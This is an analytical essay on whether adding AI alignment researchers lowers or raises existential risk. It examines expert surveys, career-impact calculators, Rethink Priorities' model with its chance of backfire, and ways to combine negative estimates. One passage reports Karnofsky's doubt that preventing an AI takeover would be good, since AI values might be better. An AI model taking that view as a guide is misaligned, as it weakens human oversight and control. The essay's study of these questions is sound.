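An older survey, probably unintentionally, gave respondents a way to report harm. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers on AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. The questionnaire asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, and for the probability if AI safety and governance received no further money or work from effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future), three overlapping movements that supply much of the field. Someone who thought these movements' work did more harm than good could have given a lower probability in answer to the second question.

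Most respondents probably gave a higher estimate of the risk without a directed effort to prevent catastrophe. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a median of about 10 per cent for the world as it is and about 25 per cent without that effort. The typical respondent therefore seems to have thought that the movements' future work would do a great deal of good.

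But two medians can hide a dissenter. Suppose that only three people had replied:

| Respondent | Risk as things are | Risk without the movements' work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 25% |
| B | 10% | 30% |
| C | 40% | 20% |
| Median | 10% | 25% |

Respondent C thinks the work doubles the risk, but the medians are exactly those the blog reports. Counting the people who resembled C would require subtracting each person's first answer from their second. Clarke and colleagues published only an abbreviated version of their results, which leaves this question out.

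The wording may also have discouraged people from reporting harm. Respondents had to assume no other important changes between the two worlds, such as changes in beliefs about AI risk. A respondent who feared spillover might have wondered whether she also had to ignore slower progress in capabilities. If she ignored it, her answer left out the main harm she expected.

Neither answer could have shown the effect of a single researcher. Respondents chose from a list of probabilities on which 9, 10 and 15 per cent were consecutive options, and even the step from 9 to 10 is 10,000 microdooms. They were also very unsure of their related judgments in the same survey about which kinds of catastrophe were most likely. Their median confidence in those was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

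### Research that might also advance capabilities

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, asked more directly about spillover in a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, described in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement was "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done." Another was that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are "mutually exclusive goals".

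Respondents generally disagreed with both statements, and Berg and colleagues describe this tendency as fairly strong. They suggest that alignment researchers think capabilities are already advancing so fast that their own work is unlikely to speed them up much. This resembles Christiano's defence of RLHF. Indifference to the speed of progress is a less likely explanation, since about two-thirds of respondents seemed to support slowing or pausing AI development.

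The answers have other possible explanations. A respondent might expect considerable spillover but think the safety gains are worth it, or might object to the words "some probability", which cover almost any useful research because nobody can be certain a finding won't help an engineer somewhere. Someone who thinks a tenth of alignment research does serious harm could still disagree with a rule against all of it. The survey is therefore good evidence that alignment researchers reject a ban on work with possible spillover, but weaker evidence that they expect little spillover.

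Respondents also generally doubted that current alignment research was on track to solve the problem or covered the range of plausible approaches well. Pessimism about alignment lowers the break-even spillover ratio. People who are pessimistic but still tolerate spillover must therefore think either that the spillover is very small or that even a small chance of success justifies a good deal of it, and the survey doesn't show which.

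Respondents also guessed what the alignment community as a whole believed. They expected their colleagues to see capabilities and alignment as incompatible, but most did not. Respondents predicted very accurately which research directions their colleagues found promising, so the error wasn't because they knew little about one another.

One possible reason is that people who worry about spillover write about it more often than people who don't. Bensinger noticed something similar in his survey, where respondents who thought catastrophe likely left many more substantial comments than those who thought it unlikely. He also misjudged his colleagues, predicting that at least 80 per cent of AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10 per cent. Among the safety and strategy researchers from those organisations who replied, 58 per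 cent did. Asking experts for their own views is therefore a more reliable way to find out how many fear harm than relying on an impression of the field.

### Asking what could backfire

Only interviewers seem to have asked experts directly whether safety work could do harm. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked each which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most, and then whether it could backfire. He often phrased the second question as whether the work could speed up capabilities.

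The experts often objected to the question. They granted that any useful safety research can, in principle, contribute to capabilities, but didn't think that doing no safety research was a serious alternative. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, considered work harmful if it makes AI systems more powerful without helping anyone understand or control them. She thought work that greatly improves understanding was worth doing even if it sped up AI development, as she expected much of it to. She compared AI development to cars driving through fog in a landscape with spikes and gold, and a cliff at the end. If the fog clears, the drivers go faster to reach the gold, but they can at least see the spikes.

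The comparison is persuasive if the drivers want to avoid the cliff and can steer, but less so if each fears that another will reach the gold first. In the models of racing, developers who knew exactly how dangerous their technology was still took large risks. McLean had worried that work on understanding AI would speed up development, but the interviews convinced him that it does good on average.

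McLean asked about the activity each expert most favoured, so the answers are a poor guide to the effect of adding a typical newcomer. Six experts named interpretability, but McLean also counted two votes against it. He doesn't report whether those two thought it does harm or wastes effort.

The strongest criticism came when McLean asked about mistakes. Adam Gleave, head of the research organisation FAR.AI, which published the interviews, said of the AI safety community's record that "it quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought much of the community's behind-the-scenes work had done net harm. Five of the 17 thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies,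 one might suspect something had gone wrong.

These are judgments about the past, and mostly about companies. Gleave's organisation still employs safety researchers and runs programmes for new ones, which makes sense if he thinks the harm has already happened or that his own recruits will do better. The same five people might also welcome another theorist at a university. McLean warns against assuming that the other 12 disagreed, because the subject didn't come up in every interview. The interviews do show that people in the field, including some senior ones, take the possibility of harm seriously and will say so when given the chance. The replies that 80,000 Hours collected about capabilities jobs suggest the same.

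Karnofsky, as quoted by Schmied, went further and put the odds that his own efforts do good close to even. His statement is unusual because he judges his own work and gives something like a number. But it covers everything he does, including his influence on policy and politics, and doesn't estimate the effect of adding another alignment researcher. Such remarks can also be exaggerated when repeated. SIGNAL's *Experts Warn That AI Safety Initiatives May Yield Net Negative Risks*, an article that AI agents wrote from a forum post, attributes the warning to experts in general but names only Karnofsky.

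### Who gives the answers

Most of the respondents work in the field they are judging:

| Study | Who answered | How a respondent could report harm |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | 75 of 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations or working independently | By giving a lower risk for a world without the movements' work |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk | Not at all |
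| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, June to October 2022 | 89 experts and 80 superforecasters | Not at all |
| McLean, March 2023 to February 2024 | 17 AI safety experts | In their own words |
| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | Only by answering "less" |
| Berg and colleagues, spring 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through the forum LessWrong | By agreeing that people should not do research with possible spillover |
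| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Only by answering "less" |

People who think alignment research does harm have a good reason not to do it, so a survey of the field can undercount them. Suppose 1,000 people consider joining the field, and 300 of them think it does more harm than good. If half of the other 700 join but only a tenth of the 300 do, a survey of the 380 who joined would find that 8 per cent hold that view, compared with 30 per cent of those who considered joining. People who join and later decide the research is harmful may leave, which would lower the figure further. Those who stay have salaries and friendships that make it uncomfortable to call the research harmful, even in an anonymous survey.

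A survey of people in the field would find few critics whether the work does good or harm, so the small number of critics is weak evidence either way. The respondents may still be right. People may join the field because they looked into the matter carefully and concluded that the work does good, and they know more about it than outsiders do.

The results also depend on which organisations the respondents work for. Bensinger also asked about the risk that AI systems won't do what the people deploying them intended. Respondents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked, put this risk at 80 per cent on average, and those from OpenAI at about 21 per cent. Five of the 27 respondents who named their employer worked at MIRI. In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, only one of 43 did, and McLean couldn't get an interview with anyone there, although several of the experts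 he did interview criticised it. MIRI's pessimism could affect its researchers' answers about harm in either direction. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard may want many more people to work on it, or may fear that ordinary alignment work mainly helps companies develop AI faster.

Critics raised the same problem with the Summit survey. One guessed that the people invited represent about 30 per cent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and complained that the organisers' reading list had promoted the worry about human takeover, which then ranked highest. An organiser replied that attendees had themselves upvoted many of the essays on the list, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them. Another commenter listed groups with different views, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause, and academic machine-learning researchers. These groups include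 some of the people most likely to say that certain safety work does harm.

Surveys of outsiders also have problems. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the AI Impacts survey may have leaned towards alarm even though it went to AI researchers in general. People who think the subject is silly may not reply to such surveys. Superforecasters have less at stake in the field, but few know how AI companies make release decisions. A survey could include all these groups, along with people who have left AI safety, and report each group's answers separately. If people who had left expected much more harm than people who had stayed, it would be worth finding out whether that was why they left.

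### The question nobody seems to have asked

No published survey appears to have asked experts for a signed answer on the marginal effect of an alignment researcher. Such a survey would need a question along these lines:

> Suppose that 100 more people start full-time work in AI alignment research next year, with skills, topics and employers similar to those of last year's newcomers. Compare this with a world in which the same 100 people do whatever they would otherwise have done. Include all resulting changes, such as those in AI capabilities, companies' decisions and reputations, competition between developers, and the work of other researchers. (1) What is your probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 if the 100 people do not join? (2) How likely is it that their joining would lower this probability, and how likely is it that it would raise it? (The two answers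 may add up to less than 100 per cent.) (3) If it lowered the probability, how large a decrease would you expect? If it raised it, how large an increase? (4) Taking both possibilities into account, what overall change do you expect? Use a plus sign for lower risk and a minus sign for higher risk. (5) What are the most important ways these people could lower the risk, and the most important ways they could raise it?

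The question is about 100 people because the effect of one is hard to imagine. One hundred is still less than a tenth of the 2025 field, so each person's effect should be close to that of the first. Dividing the overall change by 100 gives the marginal effect. Many respondents will never have heard of microdooms, so the questionnaire would have to explain the unit.

Asking separately about benefit and harm makes it possible to check an answer. Suppose a respondent gives a 60 per cent chance that the newcomers lower risk, by 1,000 microdooms if they do, and a 30 per cent chance that they raise it, by 1,500. The overall change should then be

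(0.6 × 1,000) − (0.3 × 1,500) = +150 microdooms,

or +1.5 per researcher. If she writes +800 instead, she may have given her best guess about what will happen and forgotten the less likely harm. An interviewer can show her the two figures and ask which she wants to change.

Her estimate of the risk without the newcomers is useful because they can't remove more risk than there is. If a superforecaster puts the risk at 0.38 per cent, the newcomers can remove at most 3,800 microdooms, so 100 people who removed 1,000 would eliminate more than a quarter of the risk. Harm has no such limit, so people who think catastrophe unlikely have much less room to report a benefit than to report harm, and their answers may look negative compared with those of people who are more worried.

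Any list of answers in the questionnaire should have as many options below zero as above it. Clarke and colleagues' list of probabilities had 14 options below 10 per cent and only two above 90, which could have led respondents to think low answers were normal. A list from −10 to +1,000 could similarly make harm seem rare and small. Half of the respondents could also get the question about harm first, in case the order affects the answers.

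Respondents should then answer the same question for specific kinds of newcomer, such as an engineer who improves a company's chatbot, an interpretability researcher at a university, and a theorist. Their answers would show whether experts who agree about newcomers as a whole expect harm from the same kinds.

Asking respondents to predict others' answers would also help, because alignment researchers predicted their colleagues' views on spillover badly. The Persuasion Tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize. A survey about harm should probably collect such predictions without rewarding them. In the tournament, superforecasters beat experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters, possibly because they form a small group who often discuss forecasts together. People who hold an unpopular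 view could be bad at predicting others' answers even if their own view is right, and their views are the most important ones for this kind of survey to collect.

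## Impact estimates with and without a chance of harm

People choosing a career or a grant can't wait for a survey that allows negative answers, so for more than ten years some of them have built calculators that combine several easier guesses into an estimate of one person's effect. Almost none of these estimates can go below zero, so even an expert who thinks newcomers do harm would get a result that shows a benefit.

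### Early calculators

In an online calculator from 2015, the user makes three guesses. They are the existential risk from highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work people will have done by then; the number of safety researchers when such systems arrive; and the share of the bad scenarios that twice as many researchers would avert. Call these T, N and D. A version from 2017 credits each extra researcher with a risk reduction of

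T × D / (2 × N).

If the risk is 10 per cent, the field has 1,000 researchers, and doubling the field would avert a tenth of the bad scenarios, one extra researcher lowers the risk by 5 microdooms. This estimate is cautious, since dividing the benefit of doubling equally among the 1,000 added researchers would give 10 microdooms each.

The creators expected the answer to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude. One early user complained that the calculator had replaced one baffling probability with two others, and the reply was that people have at least some intuition about these. For simplicity, the creators also left out early researchers' influence on the field's direction. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in harm, because RLHF's developers affected AI mainly through what others did with their method.

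In the 2017 version, users could enter a range of values for each guess instead of a single number. The calculator drew each value independently, which introduced a new error. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive soon, when the field has 1,000 people, or late, when it has 100,000. Someone who joins now adds one person to the field if AI arrives soon, and 100 if it arrives late, by recruiting and training others. Either way, they enlarge the field by 0.1 per cent. But independent draws will sometimes match the 100 extra people with the field of 1,000, so the average comes out at about 2.5 per cent, 25 times too high. Entering a range of 1 to 20 per cent for the share of bad scenarios averted also rules out any chance of harm, just as entering 10 per cent does.

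In a 2022 table, one author estimated the value of a career in AI safety under several sets of opinions, from very sceptical to very worried. Where safety work plausibly matters, the author started with a 10 per cent chance that alignment researchers avert a disaster that would otherwise happen, and divided this by the expected number of researchers. The author concluded that only an unusual combination of confident beliefs would make such a career look unimportant.

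The author did consider harm, and at first thought it unlikely to outweigh the benefit. A commenter then listed several ways it might. Safety researchers could give decision-makers false reassurance, draw people into capabilities research, publish dangerous ideas, or fix small failures that would have made people more careful. The author revised the text to say that such harms deserve attention but would have to be very large to outweigh a real chance of preventing extinction.

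That argument works for harms unrelated to extinction, such as a wasted salary, but not for the harms on the commenter's list, which matter because they make extinction more likely. Suppose a researcher has an even chance of lowering the risk by 10 microdooms or raising it by 12. On average she raises it by one microdoom, which means about 8,000 expected deaths if only people alive today count. Including future generations makes the expected loss vastly larger, so higher stakes make her work look worse.

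### Three estimates of one career

The informal estimates that popularised the microdoom date from 2023. They assume an existential risk from AI above 20 per cent and use three models of what one more professional achieves.

In the first, a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and each added person does less than the one before. A formula that fits this description is

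risk removed by n people = 20% × ln(n + 1) / ln(100,001).

With 350 people in the field, the next person removes 49 microdooms. The second model assumes that 350 people already lower the risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them account for 90 per cent of that reduction. Each person then removes 286 microdooms on average, though the median person removes only 31. The third model assumes that growth from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, with each added person contributing equally, so each would remove about 10 microdooms.

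The field has grown a great deal since then, and two of the three results depend heavily on its size:

| Model | 350 people | 1,100 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each addition does less than the last | 49 | 16 | 9 |
| Average share of a fixed 10-point reduction | 286 | 91 | 50 |
| Straight line | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With a field of 2,000 people, the first model's estimate therefore falls by more than four-fifths, even if views about alignment stay the same. At that size, a side effect of 10 microdooms per person would make the next person slightly harmful.

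The figure of 286 divides the credit for work among the people already in the field, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding someone. The difference is large in the first model, where 350 people also lower the risk by about 10 percentage points, an average of 291 microdooms each, but the next person lowers it by only 49.

Every model gave at least one microdoom per career. This agreement is not evidence that adding researchers reduces risk, because each model assumes that a larger workforce lowers the risk by 10 or 20 points.

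### A calculator with cautious assumptions

In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) set out to be more sceptical. Hazem, a first-year university student deciding on a career, estimated how much someone would have to donate to charities recommended by GiveWell to do as much good as one early-career safety researcher. GiveWell looks for the cheapest ways to save lives in poor countries. The average estimate was $5.1 million a year, or $13.6 million worth of good over a whole career.

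The main inputs were these:

| Input | Default | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Unknown |
| Relative fall in this risk per doubling of research effort | 5% | A forum comment |
| The researcher's work, adjusted for inexperience | 1.7 years, in a field total of about 15,000 | Publication data from Norway and an AGI forecast |
| Share of this work that nobody else would have done | 30% | Hazem's judgment |
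| People at stake | 90 billion | Birth rates and guesses about other extinction risks |
| Cost of saving a life | $4,000 | GiveWell |

Adding 1.7 years of work to 15,000 is about 0.00017 of a doubling. If each doubling removes 5 per cent of a 0.75 per cent risk, and 30 per cent of the researcher's work is additional, she lowers the risk by about 0.02 microdooms. In expectation, that saves roughly 1,700 of the 90 billion people, which is worth $6.7 million. This is about half of the published $13.6 million, so the spreadsheet presumably contains a step or a value that differs from the description. A reduction of 10 per cent per doubling would explain most of the gap. With either figure, the result is more than a thousand times smaller than the 49 microdooms from 2023.

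Hazem was least confident about the reduction in risk per doubling of work, which nobody has measured. This figure was the main support for an estimate of what the whole field achieves, but its only source was a comment made four years earlier under the 2022 career table. The commenter pointed out that the table used the average effect of a researcher, although the next researcher should add less, and suggested thinking in doublings instead. The commenter wrote that if doubling all the work done so far removed 5 to 10 per cent of the risk, the results would be similar but a little smaller. The commenter gave no evidence for this range, which was an example to show how the method would change the table.

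Hazem also varied the figure in replies to comments, giving it once as 7 per cent and later using 10 per cent in an example. The 7 per cent referred to doubling the staff, which is easier than doubling all past work. One more person is 1/1,100 of the 2025 field, a share about eight times as large as 1.7 years out of 15,000.

In May 2026, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out two more serious errors. Hazem had attributed the 0.75 per cent risk to Samotsvety, whose 2022 estimate was 25 per cent, and had cited a Samotsvety forecast from January 2026 that does not exist. Hazem added a notice at the top of the post saying that an AI model, Claude, had helped to find the sources and that the figure had probably gone unchecked. In the notice, Hazem also warns that other numbers are likely to be wrong and endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

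The forecaster thought the post was still sound as a conservative estimate, since a risk of 25 per cent makes the researcher's work about 33 times as valuable. But this assumes that her work lowers risk. If it raises risk by some fraction, using the 25 per cent figure makes the estimated harm about 33 times as large.

Hazem chose pessimistic inputs to find a minimum value for a safety career. Those inputs can shrink the benefit but can't make it negative. The post also lists beliefs that might lead someone to reject such a career, including that the risk is tiny, that the research is nearly useless, that the person is easy to replace, and that humanity could recover from a catastrophe. It doesn't list the belief that the research does harm, so the minimum applies only for people who already think the work helps.

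### A proposal to add harm

Within hours, Michael Dickens commented that the biggest thing missing from Hazem's model was the possibility of net harm. He thought the harm could come from commercial spillover and, less confidently, from crowding out longer-term research.

Hazem had not thought of this and suggested a way to include it. There would be a 90 per cent chance that safety work lowers risk by 10 per cent per doubling, and a 10 per cent chance that it raises risk by the same amount. The average is then

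(0.9 × 10%) − (0.1 × 10%) = 8% per doubling.

The estimate falls by a fifth but stays well above zero. Dickens replied that he wasn't sure about the numbers. He said he would advise people not to start a career in AI safety unless they could explain why safety work has done harm in the past and how they would avoid doing more harm. He considers working out that explanation more important than adjusting a model's inputs.

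For a person choosing a job, Dickens seems right. The 90/10 split treats harm as a single chance outcome for the whole field. If harm comes mostly from making chatbots easier to sell, our engineer is much more likely to cause it than a theorist, and she can lower that risk by changing jobs. She could learn this from a theory of how the harm happens, but not from a single percentage for the field. Before deciding whether the remaining benefit is worth it, though, she would still need to estimate how likely it is that the theory is wrong or describes a danger that has mostly passed.

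Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI objected in the same discussion that the whole difficulty lies in having a positive effect, so on his view a calculator that assumes one leaves out the hard part. He thinks it is very hard even to be neutral, because worthless research takes attention away from better work, and that researchers can easily do harm by exaggerating their progress.

### Rethink Priorities' chance of harm

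An earlier model, which Dickens helped build, already included a chance of harm. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, released it in November 2023 to compare projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk prevention. The team assumed by default that a project meant to make AI safer had a "nontrivial chance" of accidentally making it more dangerous.

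The model estimates an average by simulating the same project many times with different random values, which is known as the Monte Carlo method. For an AI project, each simulation runs roughly like this:

1. The model draws whether the project has any effect on the risk and, if so, whether the effect is good or bad.
2. It draws the size of the effect.
3. It determines whether a catastrophe happens with the project and whether one happens without it. Usually the project makes no difference.
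4. If humanity survives in only one of the two cases, the model draws how long people would have lasted and how far they would have spread, and counts the years of life gained or lost.

People who tried the model reported its default settings for a large AI project costing billions of dollars. The defaults give the project a 97.3 per cent chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70 per cent chance that the effect is good and a 30 per cent chance that it is bad. The overall chance of a bad effect is therefore 0.8 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent for a good one.

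Users have described the setting for the size of the harm in two ways. On the first description, a bad effect is 30 per cent as large as the good effect would have been. If the project has some effect, its expected benefit is then

0.7 − (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.61

of what it would be if every effect were good. Most of the loss comes from the missed benefits in the 30 per cent of cases that go wrong. The harm itself lowers the figure only from 0.70 to 0.61.

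Mo Putera, who recommended the model in a comment under Hazem's post, described the same setting for a smaller AI project as a 30 per cent rise in the probability of extinction. If that meant 30 per cent of the whole risk, the project could instead do harm in expectation. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent and success would lower it by one percentage point. A bad effect would raise it by three points, and the average reduction in risk would be (0.7 × 1) − (0.3 × 3) = −0.2 points.

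The first description is almost certainly the right one. Rethink Priorities' overview of the model doesn't define the setting, but in a companion report for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy measures harm relative to the risk the project would have removed if it had succeeded. The other description is also hard to believe for the smaller project. It would mean that failure could raise the world's extinction risk by almost a third, while success, according to a user who quoted the project's settings, lowers existential risk by between 1 and 55 microdooms.

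Duffy's report shows how much the odds of harm matter when the harm is smaller than the benefit. She modelled twelve scenarios for a $100 million project to reduce existential risk of any kind. Six of them form pairs that differ only in the chance that an effect, if there is one, is good. In each of these, the project has a 90 per cent chance of some effect, and a bad effect is between 10 and 60 per cent as large as a good one. The results below are in microdooms averted per $1 billion:

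| If the effect is good | Average with a 55% chance of a good effect | Average with a 90% chance of a good effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 500 | 80 | 160 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 150 | 320 |
| 500 to 1,500 | 350 | 720 |

Raising the chance of a good effect from 55 to 90 per cent roughly doubles the average. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $1 billion pays for 5,000 years of work, and the first row comes to 0.016 or 0.032 microdooms per researcher per year.

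None of the twelve averages is negative, and with these settings none could be. Even if a bad effect were always as large as a good one, odds of 55 to 45 would leave a small benefit. Duffy lists this among the assumptions that favour work on existential risk. The scenarios therefore allow for a project doing harm, but not for an expert's view that it does harm on average. Duffy also finds that even a slight extra aversion to making things worse can turn the estimates negative for projects with a 45 per cent chance of a bad effect.

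In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk about this research, Clatterbuck (2024) argues that projects expected to remove a great deal of risk can withstand a decent chance of backfiring, while for more realistic projects that chance becomes extremely important. This holds when the alternative is another charity, because a large benefit can shrink by half and still beat malaria nets. But if harm is always a fixed fraction of the benefit, a larger benefit doesn't change whether a project's expected value is positive or negative, because a project ten times as powerful also does ten times the damage when it goes wrong.

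### What counts as no effect

The 97.3 per cent chance of no effect seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's view that neutral work hardly exists, but the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. A commenter on the model objected that a project's effect can take any size, so the chance that it is exactly zero should be zero. A project that always has some effect can produce the same average if the effects are small enough.

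Suppose a project has a 2.7 per cent chance of having any effect. If it has one, there is a 70 per cent chance that it lowers risk by 1,000 microdooms and a 30 per cent chance that it raises risk by 300. The average benefit is about 16 microdooms. A second project that always has an effect, with the same 70/30 odds of lowering risk by 27 microdooms or raising it by 8.1, has the same average benefit. The chance of harm is 0.8 per cent for the first project and 30 per cent for the second.

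Two experts could therefore agree about a project's average effect but give very different estimates of its chance of doing harm. One might treat any effect under 50 microdooms as zero, while the other counts every change. A survey that asks for the chance of harm needs to specify the smallest effect that counts.

The same commenter suggested letting users set a separate range for the size of harms instead of reusing the range for benefits. Rethink Priorities agreed that this would be more realistic but preferred a simpler model. The choice matters here because the harms from safety work may well be distributed differently from the benefits. Most new researchers might do no measurable harm, while a rare one sets off a race between companies.

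### Why the averages change sign

By default, the model covers the next 1,000 years. Its averages become unstable when users choose a longer period. Rethink Priorities found that even with 150,000 simulations, the average value of a project to prevent extinction swings between positive and negative from one set of simulations to the next, and stabilizes only after billions of simulations.

One reason is that a project decides whether humanity survives in very few simulations. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, a set of 150,000 simulations will contain one or two such cases on average, and sometimes none.

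The few simulations that matter also differ enormously in value. In some, people would have died out soon anyway, while in others they would have spread across the galaxy, and a slight difference in how fast they spread becomes a huge difference in population over tens of thousands of years. Suppose four simulations in a set matter, and the project saves a million, 3 billion and 20 billion years of life in three of them but backfires in the fourth and destroys 5 trillion. The average over all 150,000 simulations is a loss of about 33 million years. If the project had succeeded in the fourth, the average would have been a gain of about the same size.

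The largest result therefore determines the sign of the average. The team explained that if a project backfires in a quarter of cases, about a quarter of the averages might be negative. Harm should be rarer with the defaults for the large AI project, because a bad effect is less likely than a good one and changes the risk by less. About one in nine of the simulations that matter would be harmful (0.09 out of 0.79).

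The estimates swing because a few extreme results dominate the average, which makes it hard to calculate by random sampling. The swings are not evidence that safety work might do harm on average. With the default settings, the true average is positive, which follows from the figure of 0.61 without any simulation. As a shortcut, a commenter suggested calculating the effect on the probability of extinction directly and simulating only the value of the future. The direct calculation is enough to tell whether a researcher raises or lowers risk.

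Rethink Priorities also points out an exception. The model draws the odds of backfiring and the speed of humanity's expansion independently, but they might be connected. Suppose the future is equally likely to be small, with a value of 1, or large, with a value of 1,000, and that good and bad effects are equal in size. If the project always helps when the future would be small, but has only a 40 per cent chance of helping when it would be large, it still helps in 70 per cent of cases, so it lowers the probability of extinction on average. But its expected value is negative, because it does more harm than good in the large future, where nearly all the value is. Nobody has shown that such a connection exists for AI safety research.

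### Where the defaults come from

The 70/30 split is a default setting based on the "best guesses" of Rethink Priorities team members, not on an expert survey. The team had planned to base the defaults on the best evidence and expert opinion, but had difficulty getting agreement on the values. At least some of the disagreement was within the team, which was divided over how many years ahead the model should cover by default. The team admitted that it hadn't always reached its guesses systematically, and it advised users to put very little trust in them.

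The settings for the two AI projects show why. The large project costs billions of dollars, yet its default chance of having no effect is higher than the small project's (97.3 versus 96.4 per cent). A commenter would have expected more money to raise the chances of both success and harm. A team member agreed with this reasoning and said they would probably update the settings.

The size of the benefit has a little more support. Clatterbuck reports that in surveys, researchers who study existential risk typically estimate that an effective project averts 10 to 1,000 microdooms per $1 billion. But these estimates cover only projects that work, so they don't show how often projects backfire or how much damage they do when that happens.

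Another commenter warned that many users would adopt the defaults whatever the team advised. There is some sign of this. More than two years after the model came out, Putera offered Hazem the settings for the small AI project as inspiration for a new calculator, though he added that the exact figures mattered less than finding out whether safety work is reliably beneficial. Still, a guess that nobody on the original team wanted to defend could easily have become a standard input, as the commenter's 5 to 10 per cent per doubling already had.

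The commenter who gave the warning also proposed commissioning default values from researchers who could explain them. The team thought it might be best to offer several sets, reflecting what different people believe, and let users switch between them. One set could then come from experts who think safety work does more harm than good, if the model also allowed harm to exceed the benefit.

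## How negative answers change an expected-value estimate

An expected-value estimate that allows for harm needs two numbers that most of the calculators left out: how likely the researcher is to help, and how much harm she does if she doesn't. Let p be the probability that she lowers the risk, given that she changes it at all. If she lowers it by b microdooms when she helps and raises it by k times as much when she does harm, her expected effect is

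b × (p − (1 − p) × k),

which is negative if

p < k / (1 + k).

### The break-even probability

If an additional researcher has any effect, her expected value is positive when her chance of helping rather than harming is above k/(1 + k), where k is the size of the harm divided by the size of the benefit. This break-even probability is 50 per cent if harm and benefit are equally large, 75 per cent if the harm is three times as large, and 91 per cent if it is ten times as large. At Rethink Priorities' default, where the harm is 30 per cent as large as the benefit, it is 23 per cent. The chance that she has no effect moves the estimate closer to zero but can't change its sign.

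Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, the field has 2,000 researchers, and each doubling of the field cuts the risk by 7 per cent of its current level, a figure that nobody has measured. One more researcher is about 0.00072 of a doubling, so she lowers the risk by 10.5 microdooms. If each doubling instead raises the risk by 7 per cent, she raises it by 9.8. (The harm is slightly smaller because it would take a rise of 7.5 per cent to undo a cut of 7 per cent.)

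With a 10 per cent chance that doublings raise the risk, her expected effect is

(0.9 × 10.5) − (0.1 × 9.8) = +8.4 microdooms.

With a 40 per cent chance of harm, the estimate is +2.4, and it reaches zero at about 52 per cent. A small chance of harm therefore makes little difference to the estimate, which is already uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but a chance close to one half reduces it almost to zero.

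Some people in the field put the chance that such work helps close to one half. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested odds of about 60 to 40 that work on alignment, interpretability or security will look beneficial in 20 to 50 years, if it has any effect. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, thought the odds were worse than 51 to 49 for anyone trying to improve the whole long-run future. In the worked case, 60 to 40 leaves 2.4 microdooms and 51 to 49 leaves 0.6. At 60 to 40, the estimate stays positive until the harm is 50 per cent larger than the benefit, but at 51 to 49 it turns negative if the harm is just over 4 per cent larger.

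The two men were partly answering different questions. Karnofsky agreed that 60 to 40 becomes more reasonable as the goal gets narrower. Some of his doubts are about whether preventing an AI takeover would be good, since AI systems might have better values than the people they replaced. The marginal effect concerns only the probability of a catastrophe, so its sign isn't affected by those doubts, but it is affected by his worries about false reassurance and crowding out better approaches.

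### Ten experts

Suppose ten experts each estimate the expected effect of one more researcher in microdooms: 30, 20, 15, 10, 8, 5, 2, 0, −10 and −40. The table shows the results of combining these estimates in different ways, and how those results would change if the lowest estimate were −140 instead of −40.

| Method | Result with −40 | Result with −140 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | −6 |
| Mean after setting negative answers to zero | 9 | 9 |
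| Mean after dropping negative answers | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| Median | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest answer | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Mean without the two highest and two lowest | 6.7 | 6.7 |

If the organisation trusts all ten experts equally, the mean is the expected effect. If a survey offers no answer below zero, the critics might choose the lowest option, which would produce the second row, or skip the question, which would produce the third. Either way, the result would be between two and three times the mean, even if every expert answered as honestly as the form allowed.

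The mean depends heavily on extreme answers, including optimistic ones. If the expert who said 30 had said 286, the figure from one of the 2023 estimates, the mean would be almost 30. An interviewer should therefore check an extreme answer before using it. Someone who answers −140 may have misread the unit. If not, she may think that 1,000 more researchers like this one would raise the risk by 14 percentage points, and the interviewer can ask whether she believes that.

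The median avoids this problem, but it doesn't estimate the expected effect. It would be 6.5 even if both critics had answered −10,000. That is an advantage if extreme answers are mostly mistakes. If the critics have noticed a rare but enormous harm, the median leaves it out.

### Why logarithms fail

Estimates of impact often differ by factors of ten or a hundred, so analysts like to combine them with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n answers. This is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting the result back. For answers of 1 and 100, the geometric mean is 10, while the ordinary mean is 50.5.

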